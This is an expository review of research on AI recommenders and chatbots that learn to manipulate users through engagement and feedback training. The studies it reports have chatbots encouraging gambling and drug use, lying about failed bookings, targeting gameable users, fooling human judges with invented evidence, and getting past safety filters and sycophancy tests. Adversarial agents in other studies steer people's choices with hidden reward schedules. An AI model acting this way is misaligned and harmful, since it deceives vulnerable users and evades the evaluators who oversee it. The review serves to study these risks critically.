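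However, a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then recommended only the most-clicked source, earned a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the tampering policy even though a less manipulative one was about as good. But the crude policy also showed some opposing articles by chance, so it benefited from polarisation too. And if tampering gained so little, even a modest penalty might have prevented it.

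The experiment used plain Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy in a problem this small. The neural-network version that large platforms would need has no such guarantee. The experiment therefore shows what an ideal learner would do with these users, but a real one might not find the strategy.

### Predicting and penalising changes in preference

If a platform could predict how a new recommender would change its users, it could reject the recommender before anyone used it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to make such predictions from data platforms already have. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to infer each user's preferences at every step. They could then simulate how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

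It is harder to say which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid a full answer by naming a few changes they consider "safe" and penalising departures from them. One safe option is no change. Another is the change that would happen under a recommender that picks items at random, which they call a natural preference shift. They then ask how much a person with those safer preferences would have got out of the same recommendations. In the theoretical example, conspiracy theories would score well under Bob's preferences after his conversion but badly under his earlier ones.

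To test this, the researchers simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see. Simulated users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. The scores below are session totals, and higher is better.

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By original preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
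| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The RL recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone to the same set of tastes. These users would have got nothing out of its recommendations under their original preferences. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely solved the problem, but it cut the RL system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower, but few companies would consider a 30% drop slight.

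Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model instead, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the model overestimated the sum of the unpenalised system's three scores, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A platform that relied on such a model would probably notice the problem but underestimate it.

They admit that they chose a setting in which an RL system would manipulate preferences, and that not every real setting is like this. They also define a person's preference as whatever drives her choices at the moment, and acknowledge that this leaves out long-term preferences. If someone keeps opening an app she wants to quit, the model would infer a stable preference and apply no penalty.

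### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

A chatbot writes its own replies, so it has many more ways to please someone than these recommenders, which could only choose from a list. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied *feedback gaming*, in which a system wins good ratings by harmful means. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot from Meta that behaved well in almost all of their test conversations.

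Developers often train chatbots on comparisons, in which a paid annotator reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Users rarely compare replies, but some leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a training method that can use these single verdicts. For each rated reply, it calculates

r = log [ p_new(reply) / p_old(reply) ],

where p_old and p_new are the chances of that reply before and after the current changes. Training then pushes up

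σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up, and σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down.

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, z measures how far the model has drifted overall, and β controls how soon the curve flattens. Training makes the model more likely to give replies that people liked and less likely to give those they disliked, but this effect weakens once a reply's probability has changed a lot. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to each further change.

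Williams and colleagues repeated this over many rounds. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. KTO updated the chatbot, and the next round began with the new version. There were four settings:

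| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or gamble | Encourage it |
| Booking help | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where he can't see it | Claim it worked, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
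| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

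This outcome was not obvious in advance, even with users who reward bad advice, because the chatbot's safety training discouraged it and KTO has no special method for finding new strategies. KTO relies on random variation between replies. If a slightly more indulgent reply gets a slightly better rating, the chatbot becomes a little more indulgent, and the next round starts from there.

### Why the reward favours targeting

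In those experiments, every user was *gameable*, meaning that they could give harmful replies good ratings. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth than be encouraged in a habit they know is bad, so they repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users. When only 2% were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

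Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 9.

| Policy | Average rating when 2% are gameable |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.1 |
| Honest advice for everyone | 8.9 |
| Encourage only the gameable users | 9.0 |

Targeting gameable users gets only a tenth of a point more reward than honesty, but nothing in the reward penalizes it. The chatbot's reply depends on what the user writes, so a thumbs-up from a gameable user makes it more encouraging to people who write like her, while a thumbs-down from other users makes it less encouraging to people who write like them. Making gameable users rarer may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy gets the most reward.

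Targeting also requires telling users apart. With the ratings above, encouragement has the higher expected score only when the user is more than 7/12 (about 58%) likely to be gameable. Williams and colleagues ran a version in which half the users were gameable and both kinds began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the rest. A system that targets a vulnerable group can therefore harm people outside the group by mistake.

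In the main experiment, the chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. When Williams and colleagues instead made favourite colour the only difference, with red for gameable users and blue for the others, the chatbot learned even faster to target the gameable users. They suggest that the hint of gullibility had made it more careful at first. The cue can therefore be any detail that correlates with being gameable, such as a way of phrasing things.

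This is one reason training on users may be riskier than training on paid annotators. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. It may have a lot of information about a user, especially if it keeps a memory of past conversations.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data.

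They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. In one version, the judge was given a list of principles, and in another, the rejected conversations were used as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but none of the versions they tried worked best everywhere. In booking help, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. A judge is less likely to catch a discouraging remark about the weather in New York than a false confirmation, because the remark looks less like misconduct. The user is also less likely to notice the manipulation, whereas someone with a false confirmation will eventually discover that they have no ticket.

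The filter failed for a different reason in therapy talk and political questions. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot trained on the borderline ones that remained and still learned to produce harmful replies. A filter that judges replies one at a time can miss their cumulative effect on the chatbot.

Standard safety tests didn't reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, and their harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. The tests missed the problem because they didn't include the kinds of users who triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data could even improve the scores while the harmful behaviour remained. A judge model could detect overt harm in conversations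 like those used in training, but only the developer has those conversations.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though it sometimes also showed a willingness to deceive the user. The reasoning a model writes down isn't always what produces its answer, so this may not be evidence of intent, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

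### Larger models and longer horizons

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) compared with Llama's 8 billion. Williams and colleagues spent less effort tuning the training for Gemma, so they regard these results as a lower limit. Even the largest Gemma-2 model is well behind the best systems of 2026, and the effect of greater capability is hard to predict. A stronger model might read its users better, but a developer could also use a stronger judge.

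Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they extended the horizon from one or two steps to as many as ten, although in theory longer horizons should increase harm. They attribute this to their method, because training was unstable at that length, and still expect the effect to appear with better methods. Their main results come from conversations in which the chatbot gave one or two replies. These results are strong evidence that a learner can exploit weaknesses users already have, but little evidence about whether it would create new ones over months.

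### Did the researchers build in the answer?

An obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues designed simulated users who reward harmful replies and then found that a system trained on those users' ratings gives harmful replies. They concede that parts of the design are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and in the action-advice scenario, simulated users who take the harmful step then have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.

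They reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. Since 2% of users was enough, it only has to be plausible that a small minority would sometimes reward bad replies. Some people like hearing that they are right, and others rate a reply before its consequences arrive. In booking help, users don't need a special weakness, because none of them can see that the booking failed.

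This answers the objection in part. The researchers chose what the users would reward, but the chatbot learned to look for gameable users and to replace lying with discouragement without being told to do either. The simulation can't establish whether real feedback is clear enough for a chatbot to learn the same behavior. A simulated user rates every conversation and rewards the same kind of reply each time. Someone in a crisis may not press any button, or may give a thumbs-up one day and regret it the next. If 2% of users are vulnerable but their ratings are rare and inconsistent, a system might never learn to treat them differently.

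Testing this properly would mean repeatedly training a chatbot on real people's ratings in risky conversations, which Williams and colleagues considered too costly and potentially unethical. They instead cite a lower-stakes experiment with human judges.

### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, a reward model learns to imitate human judgements, and the language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer. The other was to write computer programs. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests, which imitated the quick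 checks people had made in a pilot study.

They then asked people to judge the answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. The judges earned more for judging correctly.

Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more correct. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted also rose, from 41% to 65% on reading questions with one of the two reward models, and by 18 points on programs. The trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the sort of tests people usually try.

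Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that feedback gaming can work on real people, not only on gullible artificial users. Nobody had told the models to mislead, and the judges had a financial reason to be careful. But the models exploited the judges' lack of time to check, which is very different from exploiting addiction or loneliness. The judges also took part only after training, so the experiment doesn't show a system adapting to particular people. Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be easier to game than annotators' feedback, because the system has more information about users. That is reasonable, but Wen and colleagues didn't test it.

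### Training on real reactions

Developers can train on real users' signals at a scale that academic researchers cannot, as the makers of Chai and GPT-4o have done. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 at Meta to earn more of the heart reactions that users can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies.

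Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearting replies correlated with returning to the chatbot. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have done more of both. The researchers didn't train on retention itself, noting that such long-term signals can be much harder to model, so hearts served as a short-term substitute.

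Real feedback can be much sparser than simulated feedback. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues still had enough data to build a reward model from a million examples. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each resulting version on live users with at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions |
|---|---|
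| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began to end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. Scores for helpfulness and safety both fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight on hearts, although Han and colleagues say they raised heart reactions while maintaining both.

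As in the simulations, the reward model sometimes marked down correct refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the examples responsible, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter the problem.

This result is far milder than encouraging drug use. The safety reward may have prevented worse behavior, or real users may reward bad advice less reliably than simulated users do. Hearts were especially common in conversations where people were bonding with the AI, but the overall 28% rise is an average, so we can't tell from it whether the chatbot gave the loneliest of those users the same cheerful replies as everyone else.

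## Laboratory experiments: learned policies that steer people's choices

In a laboratory, researchers can let a trained policy act on real people one choice at a time. But a reinforcement learner may need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find a good strategy, and people respond too slowly to provide that many. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) therefore trained an agent on a model that imitated people, then tested it on real ones.

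### Training on an imitation

Dezfouli and colleagues began by fitting a *recurrent neural network* to records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions. This kind of network carries a summary of what has happened so far from one step to the next. At each step, it updates the summary with the player's last action and the resulting reward, then gives a probability for each action the player might take next. If it gave probability p to the action the player then takes, its error is −log p, which is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. Training reduces this error, which moves the network's predictions closer to what people do.

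In the second stage, the researchers froze the network and let an RL agent play against it. The agent controlled part of the game, such as which actions were rewarded, and earned its own reward whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. In two of the three games, the agent also received the network's summary of the player's history.

Finally, a real person took over making the choices. The network kept running and updated its summary after each choice, and the agent used that summary to set the next reward. The agent therefore responded to each person's history, although it had stopped learning before the person started.

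The weak point of this method is its imitation of people. Predicting someone's next move is easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) illustrates this with a very crude model that mostly repeats its last choice. In a game where the better option keeps changing, the model predicts people reasonably well because they often repeat themselves, but when it plays alone, it doesn't behave as they do. Researchers still use recurrent networks as stand-ins for people, and *mini-psych-agent* (2026) acknowledges that this relies on the network being right about situations that its human data rarely or never included. An agent that searches for weaknesses is likely to create such situations and may find faults in the imitation that no person has, a possibility that only the test on real people can rule out.

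### Two buttons with equal rewards

In the first game, participants chose between a left and a right square 100 times. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. Before each choice, the agent decided whether each square would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, so it couldn't simply pay people for choosing the target.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to records of 484 people, then recruited 157 others through Amazon Mechanical Turk. These participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares carry equal rewards. The network had chosen it 76.4% of the time. The difference may be due partly to flaws in how the network imitated people and partly to differences between the two groups.

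In simulated sessions, the agent usually began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the player had settled there, the agent rewarded that choice only some of the time. This form of variable reward schedule saved rewards for later without weakening the player's preference much. If the player strayed, the agent briefly rewarded the target more often. It used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Players saw only the result of the square they had picked, so they never learned of most of these rewards.

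The agent also adjusted to the player. One simulated player tended to try the other square, get nothing, and go straight back to the target. The agent put the other square's rewards on the turn just after each attempt, when the player had already returned to the target.

Suppose, for example, that a player chooses the target 70 times in 100 turns. The agent places the target's 25 rewards on turns when she is 90% likely to choose it, and the other square's 25 rewards on turns when she is 10% likely to choose that square. On average, she finds 22.5 rewards in 70 tries at the target (32%) and 2.5 rewards in 30 tries at the other square (8%). The target therefore seems about four times as likely to give a reward, even though both squares have the same number of rewards.

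Her preference is reasonable given the rewards she has seen, but she mistakenly treats them as a fair sample of the rewards available. The agent is choosing which rewards she sees based on what she does. Her assumption works well when people look for berries or fish, because nothing rearranges these in response to each person's choices.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent against simulated players that used Q-learning. That agent used different tactics. It paid sparingly on the target at first, then used up the other square's rewards towards the end while paying more often on the target to compensate. It got the Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the opponents, both agents did much worse:

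| Agent trained against | Tested against | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% |
| Imitation of people | Imitation of people | 76.4% |
| Imitation of people | Imitation of Q-learning | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | Imitation of people | 58.1% |

The agent's strategy was therefore at least partly specific to the type of learner it was trained on. However, the swapped tests were simulations, and nobody tested the agent trained on Q-learning with real people.

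### Mistakes and trust

The second game tested self-restraint. Participants saw 350 symbols and had to press the space bar for a common one, such as an orange circle, but not for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The agent could change only the order of the symbols, and one in ten had to be the rare kind. The 139 people who saw the agent's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so the results provide little evidence about the least attentive people.

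Two extra errors is a small effect, but the agent achieved it without seeing anyone's responses. It had learned from the network that people make more errors as the game goes on, so it moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, but not all of them, since a cluster might have made people more alert. A system can exploit a common weakness, such as a tired person's lapses, without any data about the individual.

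The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units of money and could give any part of it to a trustee, played by the agent. The experimenters tripled that part, and the agent decided how much to give back. One version of the agent was rewarded for its own earnings. It learned to repay generously at first, returning up to 75% even to investors who had risked very little. Once investments rose, it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. Playing against 209 people, it earned more than a trustee that repaid at random.

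The second version's reward depended on how close the two players' total earnings were at the end. If the investor hands over x and the trustee returns a share s of the tripled amount, the investor ends the round with 20 − x + 3xs and the trustee with 3x(1 − s). These are equal when

s = 2/3 − 10/(3x).

If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee can equalize their earnings by returning a third of what it received, which leaves both with 20. If the investor sends fewer than 5, no repayment can equalize earnings, because the investor has already kept more than the trustee received. The fair agent therefore also repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage investment, then matched its repayments to what people had invested. In games with 155 people, it left a smaller earnings gap than either the random trustee or the selfish agent.

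Both agents began by building trust, but used it differently because their objectives differed. The fair agent shows that the same method can serve people, but equal payoffs don't always leave the investor better off. An equal split gives each player 10 + x, where x is the amount invested, so an investor who risks 7 units ends the round with 17 and would have done better to keep all 20. He gains from an equal split only if he invests more than half his money.

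### How close this is to a feed

The objective in the two-button game has a realistic counterpart. If one button meant "watch another video" and the other meant "stop", rewarding the agent each time someone pressed the first would be an engagement objective.

A bigger difference is that the agent set the rewards on both buttons, so it could waste the alternative's rewards by assigning them when the participant was unlikely to choose it. A feed can't decide when sleep or a conversation with a friend will be rewarding. It can still use the agent's other tactics, such as showing a run of good videos at the start and fewer later on, and it doesn't have to give half the rewards to its competitors. But its users can leave, while the participants had agreed to make all 100 choices.

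Participants also had little reason to work out what the agent was doing and resist it. In the two-button game, someone choosing at random would earn a bonus of about 25 cents on top of a 40-cent fee, and the maximum bonus was 50 cents. People may be harder to steer when they have more to lose, or easier when the reward is friends' approval instead of a cent. The researchers didn't measure whether participants craved another game, tried to stop, or came back the next day, so the results are evidence of steering within a session but not of addiction.

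### The choice engineering competition

The two-button game comes from a contest. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to bias people's choices as strongly as possible, with the same limit of 25 rewards on each option. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule, the same for every participant, or a program that set the next reward using the person's choices so far. They could base either one on psychological principles, which Dan and Loewenstein call choice architecture, or on a quantitative model of choice, which they call choice engineering.

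There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, far too many to try on people. With a model of how people choose, a computer can search for the best one. But the model has to be right, as Dan and Loewenstein showed by testing several schedules on a simulated player that used Q-learning:

| Schedule | Choices of the favoured option |
|---|---|
| Favoured option's rewards first, the other's last | 55% |
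| Fixed, optimised for Q-learning | 64% |
| Fixed, optimised for a different model | 53% |
| Adaptive, optimised for Q-learning | 70% |
| Adaptive, optimised for a different model | 52% |

With the wrong model, even an adaptive schedule did worse than a simple rule of thumb.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein published the results in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) and concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), more than 3,000 people took part. The winning schedule used a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), which combines several tendencies in how people choose. It significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. Plonsky helped design CATIE.

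But an adaptive program based on intuition did better than any fixed schedule. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this program, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), whose 262 participants chose the favoured option 69.8% of the time, the highest figure for any entry. The claim that engineering won can therefore hold only for the fixed schedules, and even there the margin may be small. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the same team's best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winning fixed schedule.

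The idea for RaCaS came from colleagues who tried the fixed schedules and kept saying they had figured out the logic. RaCaS rewards the favoured button in a pattern that players can figure out, at first on every second press, then every third, and eventually every fifth. If the player tries the other button, the pattern stops until the player commits to the favoured one again. The program places most of the other button's rewards on turns when the favoured button would give one too, and leaves the rest until the end.

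Regular rewards held people's attention, which complicates the popular view that rewards have to be unpredictable to be compelling. But hiding the other button's rewards may have mattered as much as the regular pattern. Both versions of RaCaS used a regular pattern and hid the other button's rewards, so the contest can't separate the two effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues add that players may have liked feeling in control or wanted to avoid risk.

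Sticking with the pattern also cost players money. On average, RaCaS participants won about as much as they would have by pressing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards, while the rest won 24.6, partly because players who explored more found the rewards left over at the end. The participants were trying to win as much as they could, so this was a loss by their own standard, though only of about three cents.

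Dezfouli and colleagues' agent reached almost the same figure as RaCaS, 70%, and also learned to hide the other button's rewards, without anyone telling it what people find attractive. The two never competed directly, so the comparison is rough, but an automatic search seems to have done about as well as the best idea human experts submitted.

The effect of RaCaS was large by the usual standards of psychology, at more than one standard deviation. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. One meta-analysis found that the average effect of nudges was close to zero after correcting for publication bias. RaCaS had a hundred opportunities to adjust to each person, while many nudges have only one. But participants had nothing else to respond to, so the effect would probably be smaller in everyday life.

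### An assistant that misleads its team

An algorithm can also steer people through advice. In *Learning to Lie*, a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant whose goal was to damage the decisions of the human teams it worked with. The assistant behaved normally for 10 rounds so that the teams could get used to it, then attacked them in the next 15.

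In *Learning to Lie*, the assistant planned its attacks on 13 teams with a model of people learned from data, and on another 12 with a cognitive model adapted from earlier research. Both groups scored below the projections from their first 10 rounds, but the drop was statistically significant only with the data-driven model (p < 0.01, against p = 0.12). Tiredness or boredom after 10 rounds could also have lowered scores. They are less likely to explain the difference between the two groups, which was itself significant (p < 0.05), although 25 teams is a small sample.

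This result favours data over theory, but CATIE, a theory of choice, did best among the fixed schedules. A developer can try both kinds of model and keep whichever steers people better.

### Who is easier to steer

These averages include people whom the algorithms hardly affected. George, Iyer and colleagues claim in *Attractor Inversion* that a person's ordinary behaviour predicts how easy they will be to steer. They fitted very small recurrent networks to people's choices in a two-button game and a go/no-go game. They then asked where a network's preference would settle if the same event repeated forever, such as a player pressing one button and not winning. They call this level a *fixed point*.

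In the two-button game, the fixed point of people's preference for one button after unrewarded presses rose from about 44% to 75% (−0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds) when an adversarial agent controlled the rewards. George and colleagues found no significant change after rewarded presses. The agent seems mainly to have changed how people reacted to going unrewarded, which would fit the tactic of rewarding only some presses.

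People's fixed points at baseline correlated with their susceptibility at r = −0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation in susceptibility between people. A correlation of this size would be useful for comparing groups but unreliable for any one person. Coincidentally, about 36% of people also resisted the steering, and they had been nearly indifferent between the buttons at the start.

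The correlation may also be partly an artefact. If the agent brings everyone to the same final preference, those who start furthest from it will change the most, and a graph of change against starting point will have a slope of exactly −1, even if everyone is equally susceptible. George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86. If they measured susceptibility as the change from baseline, much of their result could come from this arithmetic.

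The study needs independent confirmation. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists it twice with different abstracts, which suggests workshop papers rather than a main-proceedings paper, though neither listing specifies this. Neither abstract gives the number of participants or the source of the data. The two games match two of those used by Dezfouli and colleagues, who made their data public, so the study may be a new analysis of that data. If so, the baseline would need explaining, because in Dezfouli and colleagues' two-button game, one group faced the agent and a different group played under ordinary conditions.

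George and colleagues propose that auditors fit a small network to each user's records and flag anyone whose fixed point drifts outside the natural range. This would require records of how people behave when nobody is steering them, and a platform that has always trained its ranking on engagement may have none.

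## Developers' reports: what deployed systems are trained to maximise

Engineers at several large platforms have published what they train their systems to maximise and how much their metrics changed as a result. They know the exact reward, which outsiders rarely do, and they can test a change on millions of randomly chosen people. But companies choose which results to publish, and most of their tests compare one engagement-trained system with another. The reported gains therefore measure the effect of the latest change, not how people would behave with a feed that ignored engagement.

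### YouTube

YouTube uses *candidate generators* to select a short list from millions of videos, then a ranking model to order it. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes training one of these generators with REINFORCE, an RL algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Recommendations that nobody clicked received zero reward. For the rest, the reward reflected the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. A video could therefore be credited with keeping someone up late, but not with a habit that takes weeks to form.

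The generator learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, and such logs are skewed. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old system showed the worst items most often. A learner that ignores the skew recommends each item in proportion to its reward times the old system's chance of showing it, so it picks the best item only 4.5% of the time. The remedy is to weight each logged example by

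π(video) / β(video),

where π is the new policy's chance of showing the video and β is the old system's. If the new policy is three times as likely to show it, the example counts three times.

An exact correction would also account for the new policy's later choices and the states they lead users into. Chen and colleagues left those factors out because they make the estimates very noisy. The generator therefore credits a video with what users did next under the old recommendations. It can learn that a clip tends to come before a long evening of viewing. It would have difficulty learning a plan in which the clip increases the reward only if certain other videos follow, like the polarising sequence in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Frequent retraining on fresh logs could still gradually bring it closer to such a plan. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE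 with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) addresses this limit by extending the weighting to several steps.

In live tests, adjusting the method for pages that show many videos at once raised watch time by 0.85%. The basic correction had no significant effect on watch time, though people watched 0.53% more videos. Both groups in each test had the same reward, so neither result measures what RL or a longer horizon contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains can't be added together, because each improvement became the baseline for the next.

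Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) later studied the same kind of recommender on an unnamed platform with billions of users, in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to reward it for turning occasional visitors into frequent ones. But only 2.3% of two million occasional visitors made that change within five months, and they took about 15 weeks on average, so the signal was too rare and too slow to train on. The researchers therefore looked for earlier behaviour that predicted the change. Two of the best predictors were how varied a person's viewing was and how soon they came back to the homepage.

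Wang and colleagues then built each predictor into the reward. In the homepage version, a video earned eleven times its normal reward if the user watched it and soon returned to the homepage to watch something else properly. Visits rose, mostly among people who had rarely visited. The researchers treat this as a better experience, reasoning that people return more often when they enjoy a service more, but people with a checking habit also return more often. The variety reward raised visits too, so a system can increase return visits without narrowing people's interests.

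RL has since moved into YouTube's ranking stage. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a small network that YouTube launched on its watch page, then on the homepage and Shorts. It orders videos by

[p_click / (p_click + p_leave)] × (R_click − R_leave).

The fraction is the chance that the user clicks the video, given that they either click it or abandon the page. R_click is the total future reward if the user clicks, and R_leave is the reward YouTube would still get from that user later if they left.

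Suppose R_leave is 6. Video A has a fraction of 0.9 and an R_click of 7, and video B has a fraction of 0.5 and an R_click of 10. Without subtracting R_leave, A scores 6.3 and B scores 5. With the subtraction, B scores higher, at 2 to 0.9, because A mostly captures viewing that would have happened elsewhere on YouTube. When Wu and colleagues set R_leave to zero, the watch page's score rose by 0.2% but the score for the whole platform fell by 0.46%. Although the formula corrects for viewing that one page takes from another, it has no term for time that YouTube takes from sleep or friends.

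The reward in YouTube's system is "user satisfaction on watches", and the two main launches raised the long-term version of this metric by 0.21% and 0.66%. This sounds better for users than watch time, but how much better depends on how YouTube measures satisfaction, which Wu and colleagues leave to another paper.

### Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has published the clearest case of RL aimed at return visits. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, train a policy to minimise

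T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

where T₁ is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next, T₂ is the following gap, and so on. They set γ to 0.95, so the gap twenty sessions ahead still counts for about 38% of the next one. For someone who opens the app five times a day, that is four days away.

The engineers also reward the policy for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, because return times alone come too late and depend on too many other factors. Heavy users return sooner whatever they see, so the engineers train separate policies for heavy and light users. Any compulsive users fall in the heavy group, so the policy for that group learns what keeps people engaged from a population in which compulsive users are relatively common.

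However, the policy only sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4, on the predictions of other models, such as how long the user will watch or whether they will comment. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals, so the policy can't choose a particular video. Such a policy could learn to weight watch time more heavily for certain users in certain states. But it could exploit a lonely viewer's tendency to engage with quarrels only if the prediction models had already captured that tendency.

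Cai and colleagues compared the policy with an ordinary search for good weights. After more than 100 days, people using the app under the policy opened it 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher, and retention after a week was 0.063% higher. They also trained simplified versions on a simulator built from real logs. Simulated users returned after 2.001 days on average when the version counted only the next gap between visits, and after 1.961 days, about 2% sooner, when it looked further ahead (γ = 0.9).

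### Generative recommenders

Since 2025 Kuaishou has been replacing its chain of separate stages with *generative recommenders*, which produce codes for videos much as a language model produces words. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes week-long tests on the main Kuaishou app and a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. The generative model alone changed time in the app by 0.01% on the main app and 0.06% on Lite. When a reward model chose among its suggestions, the gains were 0.54% and 1.24%. Nearly all the extra time therefore came from selecting for reward.

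*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) names time in the app as the system's most important metric. The engineers compared two sources of reward for training the generator with reinforcement learning. A reward model tended to increase interactions such as likes, while feedback directly from users tended to increase time in the app. Combining the two sources gave a balance of both effects.

Several reports extend these systems. *PROMISE* (2026) adds a model that scores partial suggestions to guide the search for good ones. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) comes from Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, where generative retrieval supplies 57% of what people see. In *SWIM* (2026), a generator proposes about 70 lists of videos, and a second model, which learns from whole sessions, picks one.

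| Report | Time in app | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report*, with reward model | +0.54% (main app), +1.24% (Lite) | 7-day retention measure +0.05%, +0.08% |
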